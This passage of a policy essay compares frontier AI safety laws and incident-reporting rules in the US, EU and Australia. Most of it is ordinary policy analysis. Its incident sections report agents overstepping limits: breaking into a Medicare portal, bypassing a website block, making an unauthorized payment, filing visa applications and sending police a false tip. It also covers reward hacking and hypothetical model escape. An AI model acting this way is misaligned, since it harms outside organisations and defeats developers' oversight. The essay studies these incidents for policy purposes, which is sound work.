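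The fine is also small. It is 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest company in the "large" category, and postponing a release could easily cost a developer more than $1 million. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but SB 53's civil penalty does not apply to them.

An earlier version of the bill would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to another California State Assembly analysis. The final law requires developers only to describe how they use outside assessors. It also protects employees responsible for safety if they report serious dangers or violations to the attorney general or federal authorities. This protection may be the law's best check on a misleading framework, since those employees know whether the company is following it.

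### New York: the same plan, with a regulator

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally tougher, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, objecting that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity," as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. The final version, which Hochul signed on March 27, 2026, copies California's thresholds and most of its duties, and cuts the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million.

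The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* differs mainly in who runs it. It creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, the regulator that made much of the NIST framework binding on banks. Large developers must register their owners and contacts with the office and pay its costs, which should make it less dependent on the state budget than CISA is on Congress. The office can also write rules, including ones that demand more information after an incident, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It could therefore tighten reporting without new legislation.

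### The EU: a code to sign and an office that can test models

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks it finds, keep the model secure and report serious incidents.

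A code of practice from July 2025 explains the act's duties in more detail. Developers that sign it must assess at least four risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation of people, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They must normally bring in independent evaluators, and they must send their framework and a report on each model to the Commission's AI Office. The public may see only summaries, so European officials learn more than California's do, but the public may learn less than in California. Signing is optional, but the act binds developers whether or not they sign. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, and xAI signed only its safety chapter. Meta refused, so it must show that it complies with the act in some other way.

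The code also lets developers set many of their own risk thresholds. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around publishing and carrying out such frameworks. But the Commission can also demand documents, test a model itself and require a developer to restrict or withdraw it. Under the act's timetable, the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2, 2026, by up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to delay parts of the act was aimed at high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and did not change these dates.

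### Who hears about an escaped model?

The three sets of rules differ most clearly on incident reporting.

| | California | New York, from January 2027 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | Injury or death after a loss of control or unauthorized access to the model; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer by the model | The same | Serious harm to people, property, rights or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches |
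| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | The new office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
| What the receiver can do | Review it, share it with other officials and publish yearly totals | The same, and write rules requiring more information | Demand documents, test the model and have the Commission restrict it |

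In both states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

In the earlier example, a model under test escapes its closed environment and logs in to another company's server. If it copied some files but nobody was hurt, the developer probably wouldn't have to report it under the California and New York definitions. The only trigger that might apply is deception, and only if the model tricked the developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe. Once staff realized all this had happened, the developer would have three days to tell New York and 15 days to tell California. The European code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, though it is less clear whether it covers a model not yet on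 the market.

Neither state law requires the developer to tell the server's owner. If the owner were a large European power company and the intruder could have cut off electricity, NIS2 would require the owner to warn its own authorities within 24 hours. The owner would then have a stricter reporting duty than the developer whose model broke in.

New York's original text would probably have covered the escape. It applied when a model acted without a user's request, or when the developer's controls critically failed, if the event was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. A federal draft from June 2026 did not require actual harm either, but it left out models that deceive their developers, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out. A better definition would include both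 deception and near misses, since reports of near misses can still prevent harm.

Incident reports under California's SB 53 go to a portal at the state's Cybersecurity Integration Center. The portal's web page, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, also offers local governments free membership in the Multi-State ISAC. But SB 53 lists only state officials, state agencies and the federal government as recipients of the reports. It gives Cal OES no express authority to send one to a city water department that might be the next target.

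CalMatters (2025) reported that the public can't request the reports and that officials may redact them even for lawmakers. California's first anonymized yearly summary is due from January 1, 2027, and New York's a year later. Until then, outsiders have no official count of the incidents, if any, that developers have reported.

### Attempts to override the states

Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reports that in 2025 senators tried to impose a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and rewrote the plan to tie the ban to federal broadband money. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act despite the order.

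In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, made the next attempt with the draft Great American AI Act. It would have overridden some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that it could displace three state laws on frontier developers. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered it the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but thought the loss of state laws made it harmful overall.

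In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which proposed a narrower override of state laws. It would have overridden only new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supported the bill. By December, none of the three main proposals would override stronger state laws.

### Three proposals in Congress

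*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What government could see | Evaluations by independent verifiers | Evaluations by independent verifiers | Tests by its own evaluators inside the companies, plus incident reports |
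| What it could require | Evaluations, but no federal safety standards | Approval before a model's release | Government safety standards, human oversight and limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| What it could stop | A dangerous model | The release of any advanced model without approval | A dangerous model, with emergency orders available almost at once |

The MONITOR Act is a licensing system. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. Their description fits the pressure on developers to submit their models, but a company that refuses a review today breaks no law.

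The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Government evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally as well as before release, so they could catch a model prone to escape while it was still inside the company. The developer would be liable for unintended actions its model took against third parties, including the break-in in the example. Kunreuther and Heal doubted liability because losses are hard to trace, but the developer's own logs might make this easier. The bill would also let officials require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities." Hashim and colleagues read this, together with the oversight rules, as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

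The bill's biggest weakness is that most of it, apart from the emergency powers, would take effect only 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it in March 2027, the government's standards would not start until September 2028, after many more model releases.

None of the three proposals is close to passing. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, including one that would require reporting and outside audits, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Maloy is the only Republican sponsor of any of the three proposals, and Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act. The current Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again in the next one.

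Developers are also lobbying over the text. In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is now.

### Too early, too costly or too weak?

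The oldest objection to these laws is that nobody knows enough yet to write good rules. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, take this seriously. Acting too early can lock in rules that don't work, they write, and waiting can leave people exposed to serious harm. They defend SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for later laws, while leaving the design of safety measures to the companies that have the expertise. (Two of the report's writers have since joined organizations with a stake in the law, one the state office that receives the reports and the other Anthropic.)

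That is a good argument for a reporting law, but a better one for a law with wider triggers than California's. If developers mostly have to report only after deaths or billion-dollar losses, the government will collect little evidence before the disasters the law is meant to prevent. Ziosi and colleagues themselves say California will need to make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. A state department must at least recommend changes to SB 53's definitions every year, which helps keep the law from going out of date.

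The complaint that the state laws are too burdensome is weak for the versions that passed. They apply only to companies training very large models, and a developer can meet the release requirements with the model documentation that leading companies already publish. The complaint about conflicting deadlines is fairer. In practice, a company active in both states will have to meet New York's 72-hour deadline, which matches CIRCIA's. Both states can accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule if one is adopted.

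Testing before release is a much heavier burden and requires competent testers. In its comments on a blueprint for federal rules, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a requirement to pass a federal review is binding only to the extent that the reviewing agency has the staff and tools to keep up with every release. With too few staff, the agency would have to delay safe models or approve models it hadn't properly examined. CISA's experience since 2025 makes this a realistic worry.

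Supporters of the FRONTIER Act want to solve the problem with private verifiers. In a statement collected by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI policy group Fathom, argues that a competitive market of verifiers can keep up where fixed rules can't. But if developers choose and pay their verifiers, competition could also reward lenient ones. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims already rest entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies select. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that there are only about five frontier developers, so government testing could be faster and more independent. That seems right for now, provided Congress funds the testers.

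Some critics object that existing laws require too little. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups asked Congress to let the government, not companies, set binding standards and to make independent audits mandatory. Rep. Sara Jacobs makes the same case for the SAFE AI Act in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), saying "no industry gets to police itself."

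Under SB 53, a developer can start relying on its framework without approval from California's government. Defenders of self-written plans can point out that power and pipeline companies also help write their own security rules, but FERC or TSA must approve those rules.

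## AI developers as sources of hazard and as targets

The partnership model assumes that a firm with weak security will be one of the main victims when that security fails. Colonial Pipeline lost several days of business and paid a ransom after hackers got in through an old account, so it had its own reasons to want better defenses. But an AI developer whose model breaks into another organization's server may lose very little. In that case the developer is a hazard source, a firm whose product or activity can harm others, and better information may not be enough to make it careful.

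### How a firm's share of the harm changes its decision

Suppose a safeguard costs 20 and lowers the chance of a harm of 1,000 from 0.08 to 0.03. It prevents 50 of harm on average, so it is well worth buying for society as a whole. But the firm compares the 20 only with the part of that 50 that it would bear itself.

| | Firm bears 70% of the harm | Firm bears 10% of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the safeguard | 20 | 20 |
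| Benefit to society | 50 | 50 |
| Benefit to the firm | 35 | 5 |
| Does the firm buy it? | Yes | No |
| Benefit the firm would expect if it thought the reduction was only 0.02 | 14 | 2 |

The last row shows the effect of information sharing. A firm that bears 70 percent of the harm and underestimates the safeguard expects a benefit of 14, so it doesn't buy it. A good warning raises its estimate to the true 35, and it buys. The same warning raises the other firm's estimate from 2 to 5, which is still far below 20. Only a firm that bears more than 40 percent of the harm will buy this safeguard, however well informed it is. Coordination among developers doesn't help either, because most of the victims are outside the group.

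A large enough penalty can give the firm a financial reason to adopt the safeguard. If the figures are in millions of dollars, the safeguard costs $20 million and cuts the chance of a $1 billion disaster by 5 percentage points. A firm that bears 10 percent of the harm would lose $100 million in the disaster. If it also had to pay a penalty of more than $300 million, its total loss would exceed $400 million, and the safeguard would reduce its expected loss by more than $20 million. If half of all cases never came to light, the penalty would have to exceed $600 million. California's maximum penalty for a developer that breaks its own safety plan is $1 million per violation.

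These numbers are invented. Nobody has measured what share of the harm AI developers bear, but the incidents of 2026 give a rough idea.

### Three months to tell the Australian government

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a chronology of one case, based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released in the Australian parliament. Early on June 19, Australian time, an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, and took both public and non-public data. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

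OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by August 12, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. On September 10 it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email.

OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to report it. The search was large, but the delay in reporting is hard to excuse. The Australian government's nine days also suggest that developers need a better contact than a public inbox.

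OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable." OpenAI apologized for the breach and its slow response. The government did much of the visible work. Its analysts investigated overnight, and its ministers then ordered a review. This looks more like the 10 percent column than the 70 percent one, though nobody has published either side's costs.

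### Nineteen cases and twenty visa applications

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving by mid-October. Most dated from May or June, and the company had discovered or disclosed them months later. One internal model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had initially blocked it. On June 26, another model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. OpenAI discovered the payment in September. Both models had questioned in their written reasoning whether they should go ahead.

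Anthropic has had similar cases. Aydogan (2026) reports in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* that one of the company's test models submitted a visa application through a public State Department form in May and 19 more in August. Anthropic told the department on October 8. The department had processed none of the applications. In *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*, Stan (2026) describes another test, in which a model gave Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder case. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic says that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and that it had notified each government agency involved.

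Anthropic considers four earlier incidents much more serious. In these, its models gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The same partner had built all the tests, and a setup error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records and found three of the incidents. While gathering records for METR, an outside evaluator, the company discovered tests that the search had missed, which led it to the fourth.

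| What the model did | When | When the developer knew | When the affected organization heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke into the Medicare portal | June 19 | By August 12 | September 10 |
| Entered an outside system in an Anthropic test (the fourth incident) | January | August | By September 9 |
| Submitted 20 visa applications | May and August | By October 8 | October 8 |

These three cases resulted from how the developers trained and tested their models, not from outside attackers. Forlini quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who thinks an OpenAI hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, may have happened because automated graders had rewarded cheating in earlier training. In the hospital case, OpenAI's grader had marked some of the model's responses as correct.

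A defender of the infrastructure model could rightly point out that the Medicare portal's owner needed to fix its flaw anyway, because a criminal might have used it just as easily. But a developer that cuts off internet access during a test protects every website at once, which probably takes much less work than having every website's owner find every flaw. OpenAI now blocks models from the live internet during training and evaluation, and Anthropic has turned off live access for its internal tests. Anthropic disclosed the first three break-ins on July 30 but did not turn off access soon enough to stop the visa applications in August.

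The visa applications also changed the White House's position. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) first reported that the White House's task force had declared notifying affected parties and fixing such incidents a national security obligation for AI companies, rather than a voluntary step. The task force named no penalty for companies that stay silent, so its declaration does little to change the sums in the first table.

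Almost everything the public knows about these cases comes from two companies that chose to publish them. OpenAI issued the first reports under its own disclosure framework in September (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). Developers that publish nothing may have had fewer incidents or may not have looked for them.

### Theft, where the old model fits better

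AI developers are also targets. A thief who copied a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, could run it without the developer's safeguards or sell it to a rival. The developer would lose some of its lead over competitors, which gives it a strong reason to prevent theft. The government has information about foreign spies that the developer lacks. The 1997 commission had a similar exchange in mind for power companies and banks.

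Even so, a developer may not protect itself enough. Suppose the theft of a model would cost the developer 700 and the public 300. A safeguard that costs 20 and lowers the chance of theft by 0.05 is worth 35 to the developer, so the developer buys it. Now suppose that a more dangerous model raises the public's loss to 6,300, and that a safeguard against a foreign intelligence service costs 100 for the same reduction in risk. The developer won't buy this safeguard because it is still worth only 35 to the developer, although it is worth 350 to society. A developer can therefore take security seriously and still have only enough protection to deter criminals, but not a hostile state.

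In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a report from the research organization RAND, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) consider what would make developers do more about security. They studied seven sets of security rules in American industries, including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed experts from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. They sketched three compliance models for AI developers and a fourth option based on self-regulation.

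| Approach | How it would work | Security achieved | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | A new law; inspections, government break-in tests and penalties for developers of high-risk models | High | High |
| Authorization for federal use | A developer must pass an outside audit before agencies can use its models | Medium | Medium |
| Industry-led certification | A consortium sets standards, lists certified firms publicly and can decertify them | Medium-low | Low |
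| Self-regulation with government help | Shared intelligence, expert help and access to government vetting of staff | Low | Low |

These ratings are expert judgments, since nobody has tried the compliance models on frontier developers. But it is telling that Mitch and colleagues give the lowest security rating to the option closest to the traditional partnership, even for preventing theft, the purpose for which that partnership suits AI developers best. They think only the government-enforced model could set standards high enough to protect the whole industry against hostile states. They also warn that it could impose steep costs, a drawback if the risk turns out to be modest.

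Authorization for federal use influences a developer only if it wants government customers and is allowed to have them. It would have had little influence on Anthropic after Trump told agencies to stop using its products in February 2026. The industry-led model resembles the Joint Commitment of September 2026, but it would add a review of each audit by the consortium's own committee and let the public see which firms had passed.

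The RAND models mainly address how to keep unauthorized people from getting an AI model. Tighter security of that kind doesn't stop a model from misbehaving while its developer is using it. Even if Anthropic had secured its test model perfectly, it could still have sent the State Department 20 visa applications.

### Power plants, chemical plants and software updates

Companies in older industries, like AI developers, can be both targets and sources of hazard. An explosion can destroy a chemical company's plant, but a cloud of chlorine hurts the neighbors, which helps explain why CISA's lapsed chemical program had inspectors and fines while its other programs mostly offered advice. A power company also harms others when its failure stops a hospital's equipment, but it loses revenue at the same time and its customers soon know whom to blame.

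Software vendors are a closer match. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. No attacker was involved. Delta Air Lines canceled roughly 7,000 flights and put its losses at about $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that its contract capped its liability in the single-digit millions of dollars. If they are right, CrowdStrike would owe Delta no more than about 2 percent of the airline's claimed losses, although CrowdStrike also suffered in other ways, including a sharp fall in its share price.

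AI developers expose a weakness that is older than frontier AI, since the 2012 bills and Obama's 2013 order did not cover the products of companies like them.

Asking who loses if a particular safeguard fails is more useful than asking whether a company counts as infrastructure. For an AI developer, the answer depends on the safeguard. Securing its model weights protects its own business as well as the public, so partnership can do some good there. Preventing a model from reaching other people's servers during testing mostly protects people outside the company.

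### Reputation, insurance and lawsuits

Developers may bear more of the harm than the Medicare case suggests. Embarrassing headlines can drive away customers, and both OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their testing after a series of such headlines. A serious incident can also lead to regulation. Australia now plans an AI safety regulator that could penalize developers for failing to report incidents quickly. The prospect of such rules gives developers more reason to be careful even before the rules take effect.

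Reputation gives AI developers a reason to prevent incidents only if the public learns of them, and the damage can fall on the wrong company. OpenAI and Anthropic got bad press partly because they searched their records and published what they found. A rival that never searched would look safer. Mandatory reporting helps correct this only if its definitions cover incidents in which nobody was hurt, and the state laws mostly don't cover them.

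Insurance can help if the insurer checks what it is insuring. Suppose the law made a developer pay for all the harm in the first example, and the developer bought full insurance. An insurer that could see the safeguard working might cut the premium by 50, and the developer would spend 20 to get the discount. An insurer that couldn't tell would charge the same either way, so the developer would gain nothing from the safeguard and have even less reason to buy it than the firm that bore 10 percent of the harm without insurance. Insurers also have little experience with AI to base their prices on. In late 2025, several large American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from some business policies.

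In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. Copyright law sets minimum damages for each work, so authors didn't have to prove how much each copy had cost them. Victims of an AI agent that strays into their systems usually have no legal minimum to rely on. An agency whose files a model has read may struggle to put a price on the damage, and may not learn of the intrusion for months, if ever. In Australia it isn't clear that the Medicare breach broke any law, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

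The Australian government's review suggested a "failure to prevent" offense. A company would commit a crime if it developed a model that caused harm and had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. The government has accepted the recommendation to consider such reforms but hasn't yet written the law. The offense would suit cases where an AI developer is the source of hazard, because prosecutors would look at the developer's precautions and wouldn't have to show that anyone intended the harm. Its weakness is that courts would have to interpret "reasonable" without agreed standards for testing AI agents.

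### How nuclear operators police each other

American nuclear power is the most encouraging example of an industry policing its own hazards. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, the country's nuclear utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The political scientist Joseph Rees, who wrote a history of the institute, called the companies "hostages of each other," since they feared that another accident anywhere would turn the public against all of them.

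About every two years, INPO sends a team of specialists, including staff from other companies' plants, to each nuclear plant. They watch people work for roughly two weeks and rate the plant. INPO keeps the rating from the public, but it tells the company's chief executive and presents the results to the other chief executives at a private meeting. A poor rating embarrasses the chief executive in front of peers. It can also raise the plant's premiums, because the industry's own insurer uses the ratings.

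Peer pressure alone has not always been enough. During the 1980s INPO repeatedly criticized the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, with little effect. In March 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission learned that control room operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then sent the owner a scathing assessment of its management, and the two top executives soon left. The commission's power to close the plant made INPO's criticism much harder to ignore.

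The average reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and now has fewer than one a year. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the regulator also tightened its rules after 1979, and owners had a financial incentive to keep reactors running. Both INPO and the regulator can miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had corroded most of the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The regulator had let the owner postpone an inspection, and INPO had not caught the problem during its visits.

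AI developers have some of what made the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations work, because there are only a few of them and a disaster at one would hurt the others. But a nuclear operator also bears a large part of the harm from a typical accident. The owners of Three Mile Island lost a reactor that had been in commercial service for three months, and the cleanup cost about $1 billion. Federal law adds to the shared stake by requiring every reactor's owner to contribute up to about $160 million per reactor if damages from an accident at any plant exceed that plant's own insurance. The same law caps the industry's total liability at roughly $16 billion, so the public would still bear much of the loss from a catastrophe.

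Nuclear utilities in 1979 also had little reason to fear that caution would lose them business, because most were regional monopolies that could recover their costs from customers. AI developers compete for the same customers and may worry that sharing too much about their safety work would help a rival or break antitrust law. No American regulator has clear authority to close an unsafe AI lab as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed Peach Bottom, and creating one would take an act of Congress. The companies that signed the Joint Commitment could copy INPO's private meeting much sooner, by agreeing that each chief executive will see a summary of what the auditors found at the other five.

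## Who knows more, government or industry

The 1997 commission wanted infrastructure owners and government to exchange knowledge. Frontier AI developers would gain less from such an exchange, because they hold the models, the test results, the computing power and most of the specialists. Officials who want to judge the risk mostly have to ask the developers for the evidence. This imbalance in expertise is a reason to doubt that partnership suits AI developers, even where they would bear much of the harm themselves.

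### Four kinds of knowledge

Anyone who defends or regulates a dangerous system needs to understand the threat, the system itself, the safeguards and the consequences of failure.

| | Cyber defense of infrastructure | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| The threat | Spy agencies know about hostile states' plans; security companies see most of the attacks | Developers see misuse and misbehavior first; spy agencies know more about hostile states |
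| The system | The owner knows it best, but outsiders understand the common equipment | The developer knows it best, and almost nobody else has used an unreleased model |
| The safeguards | Well established; the owner knows which ones are in place | Still experimental; developers know the most about them |
| The consequences | Owners know what an outage costs them; government sees how sectors depend on each other | Government knows more about weapons and public services; nobody has good estimates of the worst harms |

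Infrastructure and AI differ most in who knows the system. An engineer who has worked on one brand of pump controller can judge another utility's setup in a day or two, but no outsider has comparable experience with a model that only its developer has run. An AI system can also be the threat itself. Intelligence about Chinese or Russian hackers would not have helped predict that an OpenAI test model would break into Australia's Medicare portal.

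### Government never knew most of it

Companies also bring their own expertise to cyber defense. In 2013 the security company Mandiant publicly traced years of break-ins to a Chinese military unit, a year before American prosecutors charged five of the unit's officers. Another security company, FireEye, discovered the SolarWinds espionage campaign in 2020 after finding the intruders in its own network. Microsoft says it processes more than 100 trillion security signals a day. Few government agencies see nearly as much traffic, and American law limits how far spy agencies can monitor domestic networks.

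Government's information was narrower than industry's but hard to replace. The Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported in 2018 that Dutch intelligence officers had broken into a Russian hacking group's network and watched its members through a security camera in their building. A company that tried this would be committing a crime. Government networks are also useful places to look for intruders. Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, said in January 2025 that her agency had spotted the Salt Typhoon hackers on federal networks before anyone understood the scale of the telecom intrusions.

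Partnership in cyber defense required the government to know something companies wanted, but not to know more than industry overall. The government has some knowledge of this kind about AI too. Most details of nuclear weapon design are classified, so an AI developer can't lawfully write a good test of whether its model reveals them. In 2025 Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the American nuclear arsenal, jointly developed a filter to separate dangerous nuclear questions from ordinary ones.

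The NSA has a similar advantage over AI developers in its knowledge of hacking. A developer can test whether its model can break into a simulated company network, but it knows much less about whether a particular foreign agency can already do the same without the model, or which real networks would be breached first. This gap is a sensible reason for the NSA to run the classified benchmark under the 2026 executive order.

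Most of this knowledge concerns people who would misuse a model. It helps much less in judging whether a model will misbehave on its own, or how soon a more capable one will arrive. The best evidence on those questions is inside the companies.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

In the autumn of 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR looked for some of that evidence, seeking to learn how much Anthropic's models were speeding up the company's own research. If models come to do most of the work of building their successors, capabilities could grow faster than outsiders can test them.

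Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and use of AI. METR took no payment. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

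An official who relied on public data could easily have missed that AI progress was accelerating. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the scores of released models fit a single jump in progress when Mythos appeared, with the old pace continuing otherwise. The scores of unreleased models rule out that explanation.

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) under an agreement that let Anthropic remove any non-public information. METR kept the right to disclose that material had been removed and whether its findings depended on it, which they did. According to METR, Anthropic cut a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, describing it as confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers." The cuts included estimates of algorithmic progress and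 details of what might slow the research down. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR acknowledges that the public has to trust its judgment more than would be ideal, and that an evaluator who criticizes redactions may find it harder to get access next time.

METR had at least seen the evidence, which let it catch a misleading sentence. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public sentence was true on the company's estimate, but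 "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but also considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

Most outside reviews are less thorough than this one. METR (2026) based its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, mainly on what Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

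Anthropic's reason for the redactions has some merit, since publishing methods for faster research would help every rival, including the careless ones, and could make the acceleration worse. But it is a much weaker reason to withhold the material from officials who could read it in confidence than from the public.

In late November, a committee of Britain's House of Commons asked for the full version of METR's report on Anthropic. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refuses but accepts that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." The committee's chairman, Liam Byrne, replied the same day under the same title (Byrne, 2026), asking for a confidential copy by December 11 and saying that Anthropic's reasoning reinforces concerns about companies putting competition ahead of public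 safety.

Trade secrets might be safer with a government testing institute than with a congressional committee. But a company that can choose which outsiders see the evidence can pick those it finds easiest to deal with. Congress could instead demand the material, and Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic.

### Weaknesses in the internet's encryption

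Developers have been more forthcoming about encryption. Much of the internet relies on two older methods, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which are secure only while certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve. A large enough quantum computer could solve those problems, so NIST has published "post-quantum" standards based on different mathematics, and organizations have been slowly moving to them.

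In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks that its researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One weakened a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and the other worked against a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher (*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). Neither affected any system in use. On November 30 the company published research on lattices, the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards, and outside cryptographers judged that it did not threaten cryptography in use either.

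Two days later, it emerged that the companies had found something more serious and told the government privately. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports a joint statement by the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, but that these did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat." The NSA told the operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to the new standards.

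In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had "promptly reported" the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. There may be good security reasons for that, but without the dates, outsiders can't check how promptly the companies reported.

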